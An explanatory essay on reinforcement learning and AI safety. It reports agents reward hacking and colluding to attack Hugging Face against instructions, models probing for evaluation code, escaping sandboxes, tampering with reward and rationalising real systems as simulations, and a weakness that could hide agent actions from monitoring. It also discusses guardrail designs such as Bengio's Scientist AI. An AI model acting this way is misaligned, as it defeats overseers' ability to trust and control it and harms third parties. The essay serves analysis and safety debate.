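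In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue against limiting AI to what people can already do. They say developers are exhausting the best human data, and that new theorems and technologies lie outside it. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They want future agents to learn over months or years from measured consequences, such as a user's exam results or resting heart rate, instead of from a rater's opinion of a proposed action.

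They propose that user feedback should adjust which measurements make up the reward, so that people can correct a badly chosen reward before it does much damage. They concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that moving away from human data may make the systems harder to interpret.

The two sides have partly different goals. A limit at human-level performance may be acceptable to those who want more of the work good researchers already do. But a discovery that no human would have made is so rare in the base distribution that the quantilizer bound on harm offers almost no protection when selecting for one.

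### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

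Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. They had found a way to produce answers that looked correct, but their reasoning shows they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the real grader made no such check, so the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

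That was partly extreme reward hacking, but some of the behaviour doesn't fit an agent that only maximises its own score. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognised that doing so was outside their instructions. A few refused to take part. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before high rewards in training, and that behaviour can continue in a new situation where it earns no reward.

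### How much of this came from reward training

OpenAI found some direct evidence in its training records. During a run that contributed to the research model, the model increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of its tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have contributed to the attack. Agents also communicated without authorisation more often as the run went on. OpenAI believes this began when they generalised from other training, in which they were meant to cooperate.

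The test was another cause. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Impossible tasks would cause trouble for a conditioned model too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 1,000 cheats and always passes. The share of cheats among the passing attempts depends on how often honest attempts succeed:

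| Honest successes per 10,000 attempts | Cheats per 10,000 attempts | Share of successes that are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% |

When a task can't be done honestly, conditioning a model on success amounts to conditioning it on cheating, even if the demonstrators rarely cheated. The model would need a way to stop and report that the task can't be done, and the score would have to count that as a good result.

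The agents' setup also mattered. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' models have. In a test built after the incident, it found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Changing a model's instructions doesn't change its weights, so even after heavy reinforcement learning, a model's behavior still depends strongly on its context, much as a predictor's output depends on its condition.

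Anthropic has run the experiment that comes closest to isolating a cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments that models had exploited or could exploit. Each environment is a task and the program that scores it. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted computer system and attacked outside companies' systems. It would also tamper with its own reward, and would give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models went as far.

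This is good evidence that rewarding exploits can produce much more serious misbehaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show that conditioning would have avoided the problem, because the comparison model had not trained on those flawed environments. If Anthropic had instead filtered attempts by the same flawed scores and trained a predictor on the highest-scoring ones, the successful exploits would have passed the filter. Supervised training can also spread bad behaviour to other situations, as the insecure-code experiments showed.

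Anthropic investigated four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept explaining away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. When it looked for the origin in training, it found examples in reinforcement learning runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and it found no single root cause. Adding environments designed to teach good behaviour made biased reasoning less common.

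Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four, which involved seven runs in total. But this rarity is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it can reach a real system, because most runs in the records never had that opportunity. When Anthropic recreated an impossible task in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, although models may act differently in a simulation.

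These cases cannot show how much reward maximisation contributed to the failures, because none of the investigations compared the model with an equally capable one that was not trained to maximise reward, on the same tasks and with the same tools. Companies also ask for attacks in hacking tests and run the tests thousands of times, which gives unusual behaviour many chances to appear. A model that predicts what skilled human attackers would do might sometimes leave the permitted area too, as often as such people do.

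Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

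### The pauses in training

Both companies interrupted reinforcement learning during 2026, for somewhat different reasons. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added large numbers of disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. After the July incidents, it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

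*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. In a post on pacing its work, OpenAI said that a significant number of training and evaluation workloads for Astra, its next model, would remain paused until they met stricter security requirements. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

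A second pause followed in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported it hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a different incident, in which a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October.

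Before restarting training, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents test its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood separately reported weaknesses found in an earlier pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

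These measures mostly make it harder for a misbehaving agent to do damage. Neither company gave up reinforcement learning, but they did change some of the rewards. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This addresses the problem in the table above, where cheating is the only way to succeed.

The most recent delay affected pretraining, the stage that builds the predictive model. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he wanted more time to improve safeguards and that no safety incident had caused the delay. He also announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to help build its successors.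 In KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay shows that a developer can see reasons for caution in making the predictor itself more capable, but it is not a judgment on reward training.

### Building a predictor that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to avoid training agents at all. With Michael Cohen and other colleagues, he proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, weighting each theory by how well the evidence supports it:

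P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum is over the theories. The system is meant to explain why people do and say things and then give honest probabilities, whereas a model conditioned on excellent demonstrations is meant to act as a successful person would.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has three theories about what an action will do:

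| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.68% |

With a risk limit of 0.5%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only its highest-weighted theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow it. The protection depends on the list including theory C with roughly the right weight. Cohen's cautious imitator relies on a similar assumption, and for large systems nobody can compute the exact average over all plausible theories.

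A system that only answers questions can still become part of an agent. A program could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, then carry out the answer. Together they would form a planner, however the question-answering system was trained. Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail would leave a reward-trained agent in place and try to contain it, which would reduce the risk from reinforcement learning but not replace reinforcement learning itself.

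In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial funding at $40 million from philanthropic backers. In November 2026, the article said researchers were still building the honest system. The case for the system therefore still depends mainly on theory, and whether it can be as useful as reward-trained agents remains open.

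### Would less reinforcement learning be safer?

Some researchers would trust a model more if it needed much less reinforcement learning than an equally capable one. A predictor given ordinary web text will probably continue it in an ordinary way, whereas nobody can know beforehand what strategies a system will find by playing millions of games against itself. Training on fixed recordings also gives a model less opportunity to discover exploits. A developer who reached the same ability without rewards would probably have understood the task better.

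Others think we should measure how much freedom training leaves a model, rather than how much reinforcement learning it involves. For example, if a simulated robot is rewarded only for reaching the summit of a mountain 15 kilometres away, a successful robot might walk there, or it might exploit a fault in the simulated physics and fly. A reward that grades the position of every toe at every step would constrain the robot almost as tightly as imitation would. They add that a robot hardly ever learns anything from a reward as distant as the summit, because it never gets there by chance.

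Their critics reply that a system can have enough guidance to learn and still have enough freedom to surprise its designers. For example, DeepMind's program MuZero learned board games without being given the rules, and its designers could expect it to win but could not predict how. Surprising strategies do little harm in a board game, but an agent with access to real computers can succeed in many more ways that nobody wants.

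Replacing reinforcement learning with imitation may also change less than it seems to. The small model that learned from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples was not trained on reward itself, but it learned to copy a system that was. Reinforcement learning used to produce the demonstrations should count too, so many models trained only on examples have not avoided it.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach restraint. Anthropic reduced biased reasoning by adding training environments, and OpenAI is building others that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions during long tasks. Human recordings may contain few examples of these situations, since no person has worked alongside 1,200 copies of themselves. Halving all reinforcement learning would remove half of this training along with half of the flawed environments. Removing the flawed environments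 first makes more sense, but developers have to find them, and Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about environments that models could exploit.
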